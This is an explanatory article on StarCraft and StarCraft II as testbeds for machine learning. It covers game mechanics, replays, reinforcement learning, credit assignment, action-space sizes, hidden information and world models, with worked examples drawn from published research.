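# StarCraft as a testbed for machine learning, and the difficulty of using its match recordings

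## StarCraft and the ideas needed to follow its use in AI research

StarCraft is a series of science-fiction real-time strategy (RTS) games by the American company Blizzard Entertainment. In RTS games, players gather resources, build and fight simultaneously instead of taking turns. Blizzard published the first StarCraft in 1998 and StarCraft II in 2010, and both games have had professional players. Artificial intelligence researchers have used the series since about 2008 to test programs that make decisions. A match is long, each player sees only part of it, and for many years good human players were far better than any program. There are also millions of recorded human matches, but a recording mainly lists the players' commands, so most learning algorithms can do little with it until someone has reconstructed the match.

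### How a match runs

Two players start at different places on a map, each with a main building and a few workers. The workers collect two resources, minerals and vespene gas. Everything costs minerals, and the more advanced units and buildings also cost gas, which a player can collect only after constructing an extraction building on a geyser. Players spend these resources on more workers, buildings, soldiers, and research that improves the soldiers. They must construct some buildings before others. In StarCraft II, for example, a player of the human side needs a Supply Depot, which raises the number of units the player may have, and then a Barracks before producing the first Marine, a basic infantry soldier. The sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units early in a match is called the build order, and players study build orders much as chess players study openings.

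A player who spends on workers and a second base will be rich in five minutes but is weak until then. A player who spends on soldiers can attack while the other is still building. The better choice depends on the opponent, but the game shows enemy units only where the player's own units can see them, a restriction called the fog of war. Players therefore scout by sending a unit, often a worker, to look at the enemy's base. Terrain also limits vision, since units on low ground cannot see what stands on high ground, as Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*.

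When the armies meet, the player has to steer individual units within seconds, choosing targets and pulling damaged units back, while still giving orders at the base. Players call this control of units micromanagement, or "micro". Decisions about economy, buildings, technology and army composition are macromanagement, or "macro". *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) gives a range of 30 to 300 actions per minute (APM) for most people and says professionals often go above 500 in bursts. Under the rules, a player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings, which takes from a few minutes to an hour. The player who is behind usually resigns well before that by leaving the game.

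Each player also picks one of three races. The Terrans are exiled humans with versatile units, and some of their buildings can take off and slowly fly elsewhere. The Protoss have a small number of strong, expensive units. The Zerg, who resemble insects, produce cheap, weak units in large numbers. The races have no units in common, so skill with one only partly carries over to another. The pair of races in a match is called the matchup, and there are six matchups, counting those between players of the same race.

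Older research often uses "StarCraft" to mean StarCraft: Brood War, the expansion that Blizzard released in November 1998. StarCraft II keeps the three races and the two resources but has a new engine and many new units, and programs and recordings made for one game don't work in the other. The smallest unit of time that either game computes is called a frame or a game step. Brood War computes 24 per second (one every 42 milliseconds), while StarCraft II at its fast setting computes 22.4 (one every 45 milliseconds).

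### Replays

After a match, the game can save a replay, a small file from which it can run the match again. Players wanted replays long before researchers did, because a replay shows what the fog of war hid of the opponent during the match. Professionals review every game they play for this reason. Nobody kept a central collection of Brood War replays. *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (2017), for instance, used 7,649 replays that earlier researchers had scraped from three community websites for strong players. StarCraft II has an official online matchmaking system, the ladder, which gives each player a rating (MMR) similar to a chess Elo rating. Blizzard removes the names from ladder replays and publishes them in large bundles called replay packs. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) puts the public total at about 20 million games.

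### Terms from machine learning

A testbed is a shared task with fixed rules and a clear score, on which research groups can try their methods and compare the results. Commercial games are useful testbeds partly because, as Vinyals and colleagues observe, their designers made them difficult for people, so a researcher cannot tune the problem to suit an algorithm. A game can also run faster than people play it. On a full-size StarCraft II map, the software from Vinyals and colleagues computed 200 to 700 game steps per second on a single processor thread, roughly 9 to 31 times the speed of human play.

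A bot is a program that plays the game. The game state is everything true in the match at one moment, including both sides' units, positions, health, resources and research. The bot receives only an observation, the part of the game state that a player in its place could see. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. A programmer can write this rule by hand, but in machine learning it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Researchers write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy π chooses action a in situation s.

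Reinforcement learning trains a policy, π, by trial and reward. The reward is a number that measures how well things went. For StarCraft the obvious choice is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, given once, at the end of the match. The algorithm plays many matches and adjusts π to favour actions that were followed by higher rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that a video game supplies the environment, the list of actions and the reward ready-made, but considers the method a poor fit for large strategic decisions, where the reward comes late. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2019, reached the level of the top human league by combining reinforcement learning with learning from human matches.

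Behaviour cloning uses no rewards, only recorded matches, and adjusts π until the policy gives a high probability to whatever the player did next. The resulting policy copies the players' mistakes as well as their skill, so the method assumes that an expert produced the data, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Offline reinforcement learning also works from recorded matches alone, but it uses information about who won and aims for a policy that plays better than the recorded players. It can therefore learn from mediocre matches. Its main difficulty arises when the finished policy encounters situations that are not in the recordings. In Mathieu and colleagues' StarCraft II benchmark, researchers may run new matches to measure a policy but not to train it.

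### From Buro's call to the StarCraft II Learning Environment

In 2003 Michael Buro, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, called on AI researchers to take up RTS games. Buro and Furtak set out that call in full in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*. They started from board games, where programs could often outdo human planning just by enumerating moves. Enumeration breaks down when hundreds of objects move at once and much of the map is out of sight, so RTS games would force researchers to work on planning against an opponent in real time, making decisions under uncertainty, learning an opponent's habits, and reasoning about space and time.

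One of Buro and Furtak's examples comes from Warcraft II, an earlier Blizzard game. Strips of trees sealed off the players' starting corners, and a gold mine lay in the centre of the map. Human players soon saw that they had to cut through the trees at once and claim the mine. The computer player started chopping only when it had run out of gold, and it lost. Buro and Furtak also saw military training and command systems as applications. They thought the chances of a strong program within a couple of years were good, but their estimate was more than a decade too early.

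The immediate obstacle was that commercial games had no programming interface through which an outside program could read the situation and give orders. Buro's group therefore wrote a free RTS engine, ORTS, and held competitions on it from 2006 to 2009. According to Game Developer's *A Brief History of RTS AI Research*, ORTS lacked expert human players to measure a bot against. Wargus, an open-source clone of Warcraft II that other groups used, had no active player base either, and no replays to analyse.

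In 2009 volunteers released BWAPI, the Brood War Application Programming Interface, which lets programs play StarCraft. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* recounts that they had to reverse-engineer the game so that BWAPI could read data from its memory and write commands into it while it ran. A bot can query the units on the map and give each one its orders. By default BWAPI withholds enemy units in the fog of war, so the bot has to work with partial information, as a person does. BWAPI's documentation describes the software as a third-party "hack" that violates the game's licence. *Using StarCraft as a Game AI Testbed* (2009), a Grand Text Auto blog post from the first months of BWAPI, argued for moving to StarCraft because it was a robust commercial game with a huge number of recorded games to analyse, and because its distinct races, deep technology and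 many maps made it more complex than the research systems of the time.

The first StarCraft bot competition followed in 2010, at AIIDE, a conference on AI and digital entertainment. Buro and Churchill (2012), in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions*, count 17 entries for the full game. They are drawn to real-time strategy games because people cope with the complexity and still beat the machines; they do not find complexity alone a convincing reason to study them. In 2011 Oriol Vinyals, a former professional player, easily defeated Skynet, the winner of that year's AIIDE competition, by changing strategy mid-match in a way Skynet could not counter. This is a good reason to choose a game, but only until programs play as well as people.

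Researchers in computational intelligence took up StarCraft at almost the same time. IEEE's *Computational Intelligence* defines the field as neural networks, evolutionary computation and fuzzy logic. It relies on learning from data rather than on the explicit rules of classical AI. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones with random changes, and repeat. Fuzzy systems work with degrees, so an army can be "strong" to degree 0.7 instead of simply strong or not.

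The field's conference on games announced its own StarCraft contest in 2010. The organisers wrote that RTS was one of the few major genres in which bots had little chance against expert players without cheating, and that StarCraft was both very popular and extremely well balanced (CIG 2010). They also had Blizzard's consent to use BWAPI. Two years later the organisers again cited popularity and balance, saying these made the game an ideal candidate for testing different approaches (CIG 2012). Balance matters in a contest because, when the races are evenly matched, a bot's results depend more on how it plays than on which race its author picked. The organisers wanted a hard and fair contest open to any approach, and none of their reasons was specific to neural networks or evolution. Their first contest produced no winner because the terrain-analysis software in many of the bots crashed on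 the custom maps.

In their 2013 survey, Ontañón and colleagues called StarCraft the "unified test-bed" for RTS research. They were interested in RTS games because these are smaller, simpler worlds that share some of the difficulties of road traffic, finance and the weather, which are large, changing environments about which nobody has complete information. They hoped, but did not show, that methods developed for the games would carry over to these areas. They also noted that researchers had already assembled large sets of match replays, but that learning from them automatically was still an open problem.

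Blizzard and DeepMind announced a collaboration in 2016 and released the StarCraft II Learning Environment in 2017. Oriol Vinyals was first author of the paper. Blizzard supplied an official interface, so researchers did not have to hack into the game, and a version of StarCraft II for Linux. DeepMind added PySC2, a Python layer that makes the interface convenient for reinforcement learning. PySC2 presents the match as a stack of small grids, each giving one property, such as unit type, health or visibility, for every point of the screen or the overview map. Its actions, built from about 300 basic functions, imitate a person's use of mouse and keyboard. The bot moves a camera, selects units by drawing a rectangle, and then gives the order.

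The release also included a "raw" interface, closer to BWAPI, which lists all visible units and lets a program give orders directly to each. Vinyals and colleagues advised against using it to compare programs with people, who have to look through a camera and cannot command every unit separately. They also expected the human-like actions to make it simpler to learn from replays. In later work at DeepMind, Mathieu and colleagues nevertheless built their programs on the raw interface.

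Vinyals and colleagues chose StarCraft II for reasons that partly repeat Buro's: several players, hidden information, an enormous choice of actions, and early decisions whose effects may appear only thousands of steps later. They also cited the large pool of human players, including amateurs who could still beat the best bots, and a stock of replays that grew as people played. Their first experiments show why the replays mattered. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning against the easiest opponent built into the game, Terran against Terran. Each network made 600 million decisions, one every eight game steps, or nearly seven years of play. None of the networks rewarded for winning won a match. The most successful one lifted its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach, and held out until the 30-minute limit made the match a tie.

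They also tried a more generous reward, the running score that Blizzard computes from a player's resources, research, units and buildings. Mining raises this score, while spending the minerals on a building leaves it unchanged. Most of the networks kept their first workers mining and built nothing. The researchers concluded that the full game was a hard problem for reinforcement learning, especially without other sources of information such as human replays. Their own first attempts at learning from replays used 800,000 games from the ladder.

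## Long matches and the number of possible actions

The 2017 networks that learned only from wins and losses got one piece of feedback per match. An average two-player ladder match of StarCraft II lasts about 11 minutes, or roughly 15,000 game steps, according to Mathieu and colleagues. Players issue a command on only about one step in twelve, but they still make some 1,250 decisions before the result. Blizzard's running score changes during the match, but only the result measures exactly what a player wants.

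### Credit assignment and the discount

A player might skip scouting in the second minute and lose in the ninth to an attack that a scout would have revealed. The lost battle comes right before the defeat, but the mistake came more than 9,000 game steps earlier. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each action contributed to a later result.

Reinforcement learning estimates statistically which actions help win a match. In the simplest version, the algorithm makes every action of a won match somewhat more likely, including the bad ones, and every action of a lost match less likely. Good actions turn up in wins more often than bad ones, so the errors cancel out over many matches, but the number needed can be very large. If one decision raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes about 20,000 matches with the decision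 and 20,000 without it.

To reduce the noise, most programs also train a value function, v(s), which estimates the final result from situation s. The algorithm behind the 2017 networks weighted each action by G − v(s), the reward that followed minus the predicted reward. Actions that lead to a win from a hopeless position therefore get a large weight, while those that lead to a win from a dominant position get almost none. This helps only if the estimate is good. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) gave AlphaStar's value function information from both sides of the match during training, although the policy received information only from its own side. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%.

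Many algorithms also apply a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a reward once for every step that separates it from the action. When the only reward, r, is the result at the last step T, an action at step t receives

G = γ^(T − t) × r.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common setting for shorter tasks, the first step of an average match receives 0.99^15,000, or about 3 × 10^−66, of the final reward, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The reward halves every 69 steps, or about three seconds of play. With γ = 0.9999, it halves about every five minutes, and the first step receives 22%. Counting only the steps on which the player acts, as researchers also do when they convert replays, reduces the match to about 1,250 steps, but with γ = 0.99 the first step still receives less than four millionths of the reward.

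AlphaStar used no discount (γ = 1) because Vinyals and colleagues wanted the reward "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". A discount distorts that goal. At γ = 0.9999, a win after five minutes is worth 0.51 and a win after twenty minutes only 0.07. An early attack that settles the match at five minutes and wins 60% of the time would have an expected reward of 0.51 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10. A patient plan that settles it at twenty minutes and wins 90% of the time would have an expected reward of 0.07 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.05, so the algorithm would learn to attack. A discount also rewards a losing program for dragging out the match.

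Having no discount adds noise, because the first action is credited in full with the effects of everything that happens after it. For some of their later programs, Mathieu and colleagues went back to a mild discount of 0.99995 per game step, which credits the first action of an average match with 47% of the reward.

### How many choices there are

An AlphaStar action has four parts. The program decides what to do (several hundred action types, such as moving or building a worker), which of its units should do it, where on the map or to which unit, and how long to wait before it looks and acts again. Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at about 10^26 per step. One set of round numbers that gives roughly this total is 300 action types, a grid of 256 × 256 target points, 100 possible waiting times and any subset of 55 units:

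300 × 65,536 × 100 × 2^55 ≈ 7 × 10^25.

The product of the first three factors is only 2 × 10^9. The rest comes from the choice of units. Each unit can be in the group or out of it, so every additional unit doubles the count. With ten units the total would be 2 × 10^12, and with a hundred about 2.5 × 10^39. Many of these combinations are useless or nearly identical. For example, sending 40 soldiers to one point and sending them to the point beside it count as different actions, but they have practically the same effect.

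Atari games, the standard test for reinforcement learning before StarCraft, each have 18 possible actions. According to Ontañón and colleagues, a chess game has about 35 possible moves per turn and lasts about 80 turns, while a Go game has 30 to 300 possible moves per turn and lasts 150 to 200 turns.

Published figures for the number of possible actions in StarCraft differ enormously. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues estimated about 10^8, depending on the screen resolution, for the interface that imitates mouse and keyboard. Selection rectangles probably account for most of these. On a screen of 84 × 84 points, two opposite corners can lie in 84^4 ways, about 5 × 10^7, and the player can either replace the current selection or add to it, which doubles the number to about 10^8. Sending the selected units somewhere takes another action. The raw interface, which AlphaStar used, combines selection,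 order and target in one action, which partly explains why its figure is much higher, at 10^26.

The survey by Ontañón and colleagues estimates 10^50 to 10^200 possible actions per frame in Brood War. A bot connected through BWAPI can give every unit a separate order in the same frame, so n units with u options each make u^n combinations. The survey assumes 50 to 200 units and cautiously sets u at 10. Units typically have 20 to 30 possible actions even if they can move in only eight directions, but not all units can act in every frame. *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) cites the same survey for 30^50 to 30^200, which is about 10^74 to 10^295. *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* (2018) assumes 25 actions for each of 50 units, which gives about 10^70.

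*Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) states that such numbers depend on the player being able to control all units simultaneously. No person can do this, since someone who gives 300 commands a minute gives only one about every five frames.

| Game and interface | Choices at one decision | What counts as one choice |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 18 | one joystick and button position |
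| Chess | about 35 | one legal move |
| Go | 30 to 300 | one legal move |
| StarCraft II, mouse and keyboard | about 10^8 | one selection, camera movement or order |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar | about 10^26 | one order to any group of units, with target and waiting time |
| Brood War through BWAPI | 10^50 to 10^200 | a separate order for every unit |

These differences multiply over a whole match. A player with 10^50 choices in each of 36,000 frames, the survey's figure for a 25-minute match, has 10^1,800,000 possible sequences of actions. AlphaStar's 10^26 choices at each of 1,250 decisions give 10^32,500. Chess has about 10^123. StarCraft is far larger by either count, but a figure for its size is hard to interpret without the interface and match length it assumes.

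Another often-quoted number, 10^1685, is an estimate of possible game states rather than actions. In their survey, Ontañón and colleagues assumed a map of 128 × 128 squares, which gives each unit 16,384 possible positions, and 400 units, the maximum for two players, so the total is 16,384^400 ≈ 10^1685. They call this an initial number because it leaves out health, energy and what each unit is doing. It also depends heavily on the assumptions. They expect 50 to 400 units on the map, and 50 units would give 10^211. Units in Brood War move on a grid four times finer in each direction, which would raise the figure for 400 units to 10^2167.

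*Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* does include the other properties and counts 10^45 possible states for a single unit. A hundred such units together have (10^45)^100 = 10^4,500 possible states. The paper gives the far larger number 100^(10^45), which swaps the base and the exponent.

State counts are a poor guide to difficulty. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) lists 10^6000 states for Atari, far more than for StarCraft, because the Atari figure counts every possible combination of pixel values over four frames. *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as an Evaluation Domain for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calculates about 10^14,000 states for a turn-based dungeon game in which the player never has more than about 1,000 available actions. A learning program encounters only a tiny fraction of the states in any of these games, and whether it finds a reward at all matters much more than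 how many states there are.

### Why random exploration fails

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the program has already tried, and at the start it tries things at random. The 2017 release included a practice map for producing as many Marines as possible within a time limit, with the available actions restricted to the minimum needed. A random policy averaged less than one Marine, the best trained network averaged six, and a novice-level human tester averaged 138.

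A program that already plays decently has a different problem, which Vinyals and colleagues illustrate with air units. A policy may have learned to build ground units and fight well with them. If it then builds a few aircraft, it spends resources on units it can't yet handle and loses more often, so training makes it less likely to build aircraft. The program would have to build aircraft and use them skilfully in the same match to learn that they can be worth having, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Even if this took only ten decisions in the right order, and the policy made each with a probability of one in ten, the sequence would occur on average once in ten billion matches. By comparison, the researchers ran about 130 million matches to compare AlphaStar's many versions with one another.

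They therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate the players in human replays. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized for straying from the imitation policy, and in part of the training it received an extra reward for following a build order taken from a human match. The team measured how much this helped in a smaller setup with one map and only Protoss players. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the weakest built-in opponent they tested scores 418. The program reached 1,540 with all the human data and 149 without any. Reinforcement learning alone thus scored below the weakest built-in opponent in this experiment, though it might have improved with more computing time.

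A program can sometimes learn from a sparse reward without human data. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a much simpler RTS game, in which two players spread their armies over a grid of at most 23 × 23 cells and try to capture each other's base. A player has at most 4,761 choices per turn. Here too, a random policy hardly ever captured the enemy base from the normal starting positions, so there was almost nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore started with the bases two to six cells apart and moved them further apart whenever the program won at least 60% of its test games against a random opponent, until they reached the normal distance. Trained with only the win/loss reward and no human matches, the finished program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. StarCraft has no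 equally simple adjustment, because moving the bases closer together does not shorten the series of buildings that a player needs before the first soldier.

### Choosing an action in parts

A network cannot have a separate output for each of 10^26 actions. The usual solution is to choose the parts one after another, each in light of the parts already chosen. If the action a consists of the parts a₀, a₁ and so on up to a_L, the chain rule of probability gives

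π(a | s) = π(a₀ | s) × π(a₁ | a₀, s) × … × π(a_L | a₀, …, a_(L−1), s).

In the example above, the network then needs 300 outputs for the action type, 100 for the waiting time, 55 for the units and 65,536 for the target. Because these sizes are added rather than multiplied, the total is about 66,000 instead of 10^26.

Mathieu and colleagues split an action into seven parts. Their network first picks the type, for example "repair", and then the waiting time. Next it sets whether the order joins a queue and how often it repeats. It then selects up to 64 units one at a time, and finally a target unit or a point on the map. Because the network picks the type first, it can use that choice when selecting units, for example by selecting only workers for a repair.

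For simplicity, Vinyals and colleagues had the 2017 networks choose all parts of an action independently. Suppose a good player would either attack in the north or retreat to the south, with equal probability. A policy with independent parts can learn that attacking and retreating are equally common, as are north and south, but half the time it will attack in the south or retreat to the north.

The first version of AlphaStar's imitation policy never beat a strong built-in opponent. Letting the network choose its own waiting times raised the win rate to 7%, and adding a component that picks units from the list one by one raised it to 36%. Further changes to how the network processed the units and the map raised it to 87%.

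The chain rule makes the choice of action computable, but it does not reduce the number of possible actions, so a random policy is just as unlikely as before to find a useful sequence.

### Grouping commands into larger actions

Macro actions reduce the number of choices. Each is a fixed routine that carries out a whole task, such as constructing a particular building, so the policy only has to decide when to call it. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) defines 165 of them for Zerg: 13 for buildings, 22 for producing units, 27 for research, 3 for gathering resources and 100 for combat. Most of the combat actions send the army from one zone of the map to attack another.

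They give two reasons for using macro actions. First, StarCraft has thousands of rules that a person reads in a tutorial but a program must find by trial and error. For example, a Roach, a Zerg soldier, costs 75 minerals and 25 gas, and a player can produce one only after a worker has built a Roach Warren. Second, many decisions hardly matter. The timing of the Roach Warren matters a great deal, but which worker builds it and exactly where it stands matter very little. The macro action therefore picks a random worker and a random valid location.

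With this list of macro actions, a program that learned from scratch on a single graphics processor beat the strongest built-in opponents within one or two days. At three of the ten difficulty levels, the built-in opponent has unfair advantages, such as a full view of the map or faster resource gathering. The 2017 networks had failed against the easiest level on the same map. Those networks played Terran, and other details also differed, but the macro actions clearly made the problem much easier.

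However, the program can never learn anything its designers left out. Because it places buildings at random, it cannot discover that a row of them can block an entrance. Hand-written routines control its units in battle, so it cannot improve its micromanagement beyond them. Playing another race would require another list. Sun and colleagues also built a second bot that used only hand-written rules, and it too beat all ten levels, so it is hard to tell how much of the first bot's result comes from learning.

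Replays can suggest which commands to group. For *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), researchers searched an expert's replays for the most frequent sequences of actions. They threw out the many sequences that were mostly camera movements, but still had to write code by hand for each one they kept.

In *Two-Bridge*, Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) object to this dependence on hand-made parts and simplify the game instead. Their program commands five Marines on a small map without an economy or fog of war. Each Marine can stand still, move in one of eight directions or attack one of the enemies, so against five enemies the team has 14^5, or about 540,000, joint choices. The researchers also reward the program for getting closer to its target, so it gets feedback during the match instead of only at the end.

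## Hidden information and opponents who adapt

Panda and colleagues switched off the fog of war on their small map. In the full game, the fog hides most of what a player would like to know about the opponent, such as army size, buildings under construction and research in progress. Two matches can look the same to a player after four minutes but require opposite decisions, because in one of them the opponent has spent everything on an attack.

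Researchers model a game with hidden information as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of the possible game states, actions and observations, a reward, a discount factor and two probability rules. The transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. The observation rule O(o | s′) gives the probability of seeing o when the state is s′. A chess player needs practically nothing but the current board position to choose a move, but a player in a POMDP also needs earlier observations, because they carry information about the hidden part of the state.

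### Updating a belief

A belief state assigns a probability to every possible game state, given everything the player has seen and done so far. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s),

where the sum runs over all earlier states s. The sum carries the old belief forward in time, and the factor O favours the states that fit the new observation. The sign ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In StarCraft the opponent acts too, so T has to include a guess about the opponent's behaviour.

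Suppose a Terran player in Brood War faces a Protoss opponent who is planning either an ordinary ground attack or a "Reaver drop", in which a transport aircraft carries a Reaver, a slow and powerful ground unit, behind the Terran defences to kill workers. From past matches, the player estimates a 30% chance of a drop. A drop requires a Robotics Facility. Suppose also that by this point, Protoss players have built one in 90% of matches with a drop and 20% of those with a ground attack.

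The player now sends a scout, who may miss the building even if it is there. Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games*, found that human players spotted an existing Robotics Facility with a probability of 0.37. The scout therefore sees one with a probability of 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.333 under the first plan and 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.074 under the second. If it does, Bayes' rule gives

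P(drop | seen) = (0.3 × 0.333) / (0.3 × 0.333 + 0.7 × 0.074) = 0.66.

| What the player knows | Reaver drop | Ground attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before scouting | 30% | 70% |
| The scout saw a Robotics Facility | 66% | 34% |
| A brief look (0.37) found none | 24% | 76% |
| A thorough look (0.95) found none | 7% | 93% |

Seeing nothing is also evidence, but its strength depends on how thoroughly the player scouted. Hostetler and colleagues measured scouting effort as the share of the opponent's main base and nearest expansion that the player had seen.

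### What scouting costs

A worker that is scouting gathers no minerals, and the opponent will try to kill it before it sees anything useful. Scouting is worthwhile only if the information can change a decision. Suppose a player who builds defences against the drop wins 50% of matches against either attack, while a player who skips them wins 60% against a ground attack but only 20% against a drop. Without scouting, building the defences is slightly better, with an overall win rate of 50% rather than 48%. A player who scouts can skip them whenever the scout finds no sign of a drop. A brief look raises the overall win rate by about half a percentage point and a thorough one raises it by 4.4 points, before accounting for the lost minerals and the risk of losing the worker.

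Hostetler and colleagues studied 509 Protoss–Terran matches and found that scouting peaked between about two and a half and four and a half minutes into the match. Before that, there is little to see. The researchers suggest that players have settled on the time that best balances the chance of getting a look with the value of what they might find.

A program also has to remember what its scouts saw. If it chose its actions from the current observation alone, it would forget an army as soon as the army went back into the fog. AlphaStar's policy takes in all observations since the start of the match through a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that passes a list of numbers from each step to the next and learns what to keep in it. The list serves as a belief state, although nobody can read probabilities directly from it.

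Another option is to estimate hidden information separately from making decisions. The program in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained against itself with the fog of war switched off. For matches with fog, a scouting module sends Overlords, slow flying Zerg units, to fixed places on the map. The module keeps a running average of the number of enemy units they see, predicts where the enemy is, and passes both to the rest of the program.

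### Estimating what is out of sight

Most hand-written bots assume that an enemy unit is still where they last saw it. This works for buildings but soon fails for an army. *STARDATA* (Lin, Gehring and colleagues, 2017) mentions that researchers have instead used Kalman filters and particle filters, both standard tools from robotics.

A Kalman filter stores a best guess of the unit's position and a variance, which measures how uncertain the guess is. While the unit is out of sight, the filter moves the guess at the unit's last known speed and increases the variance. A new sighting moves the guess towards the observed position. The basic filter assumes that the possible positions form a single bell-shaped distribution. If the unit came to a fork in the road, the best guess may therefore lie between the two branches, possibly inside a cliff.

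A particle filter represents the possible positions with many particles, each of which moves independently. Of 1,000 particles, 400 might take the left branch and 600 the right. If the player then sees that the left branch is empty, the filter deletes those 400, leaving the 600 on the right.

This becomes awkward with several identical enemies, because a player who sees a soldier can't tell which of the earlier ones it is. Weber, Mateas and Jhala (2011), in *A Particle Model for State Estimation in Real-Time Strategy Games*, therefore used one particle per unit and let its weight fade. They tuned the speeds and fading rates on expert replays. In matches of Protoss against Zerg, the tuned model dropped a flying attacker after about 6 seconds and a ground attacker after 22, but never dropped a building or a worker. They scored the model on a scale where 0 means dropping every unit that leaves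 sight and 1 means perfectly tracking every unit seen so far. The tuned model scored 0.74, compared with 0.67 for assuming that each unit stays where it was last seen.

These methods track only units that the player has already seen. Estimating the rest requires data on what opponents usually build. Hostetler and colleagues estimated how many units of each type the opponent had during the opening. Storing a probability for every possible combination of counts would be infeasible, because 20 unit types with ten possible counts each give 10^20 combinations. They assumed instead that the opponent follows a hidden strategy, which can take 30 values and may change every 30 seconds. Given the history of that strategy, the model treats the counts of different unit types as independent of one another. The program samples many possible histories, weights each by how well it fits what the scouts saw,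 and works out the counts one type at a time.

They also had to account for units standing close together. A scout that sees one worker is probably looking at the minerals and will see most of the others too, so seeing ten workers is much weaker evidence than ten independent sightings would be.

From the first scouting onwards, the model estimated the numbers of common Protoss soldiers better than a baseline that predicted the average for that time. It did worse for workers during most of the opening, because nearly everyone builds them at the same pace, so the average is hard to beat. The model also handles time poorly and sometimes predicts a soldier earlier than the rules allow. In one match with a Reaver drop, the Terran player scouted the Robotics Facility after about three minutes, but the model still gave the standard continuation a higher probability. Two minutes later the player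 saw the building that Reavers require, and the model's predicted probability of a Reaver rose considerably, about half a minute before the opponent built one. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this match partly because the scouting was unusually good.

Build-order prediction forecasts the sequence in which an opponent constructs buildings. The model in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft* (2011) assigns probabilities to the sets of buildings the opponent may have. It could predict up to four buildings ahead with an average error of less than one building, and still three ahead when the researchers randomly corrupted 30% of the observations.

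Neural networks can learn such regularities from replays without a hand-made list of strategies, because running a replay shows both what the player saw and what was there. The "defogger" in *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games* learned from about 59,000 human Brood War matches. It divides the map into coarse squares and predicts how many units of each type are in each square, now or up to 30 seconds ahead. It was evaluated with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly predicted units. For hidden units 15 seconds ahead, the network scored 0.48 and the best hand-written rule 0.26. For the opponent's building types, the scores were closer, at 0.94 and 0.88, because much can already be inferred by rule from the order in which the game requires buildings.

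### A world model that takes the player's own actions into account

The defogger predicts how a match will probably continue, but a player choosing between two actions needs a prediction for each. A world model provides these by estimating the next observation from the current one and a proposed action. The game engine could compute the result exactly, but only from the full game state, which no player can see.

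Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, built a world model from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They wrote each observation as text in five parts: resources and research, work in progress, the player's own units, the player's own buildings, and visible enemies. The model reads this text and the player's planned commands, then writes a prediction of what the player will observe five seconds later. To collect data, they had a rule-based bot play 100 Terran-against-Terran matches on one map against the game's built-in opponents. About 80 of these matches supplied the 50,407 training examples.

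The obvious baseline is to copy the present observation and predict that nothing changes. In the comparison below, lower numbers are better.

| Error when predicting five seconds ahead | Copying the present | Trained world model |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals (relative error) | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Progress of construction, production and research (percentage points) | 24.8 | 0.4 |
| Positions of own units and buildings | 8.4 | 3.5 |
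| Positions of visible enemy units and buildings | 16.1 | 18.1 |

The model learned the player's own economy very well, but it predicted the enemy's positions worse than copying did. Part of the reason is the scoring, which adds a large penalty for every predicted unit that isn't there. When the player's units walked into unexplored territory, the model sometimes predicted defenders there, a sensible guess that raises the error sharply when it is wrong. Adding two earlier observations to the model's input reduced the enemy error only to 17.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better predictions probably need a longer memory and an explicit belief state.

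One experiment tested whether the predictions help in play. A separate language model proposed an action, the world model forecast the result, and the language model could then revise the action based on the forecast. In one example, the language model proposed building a Supply Depot. The forecast showed that this would leave only 50 minerals, while the player already had room for 18 more units, so the language model trained a worker instead.

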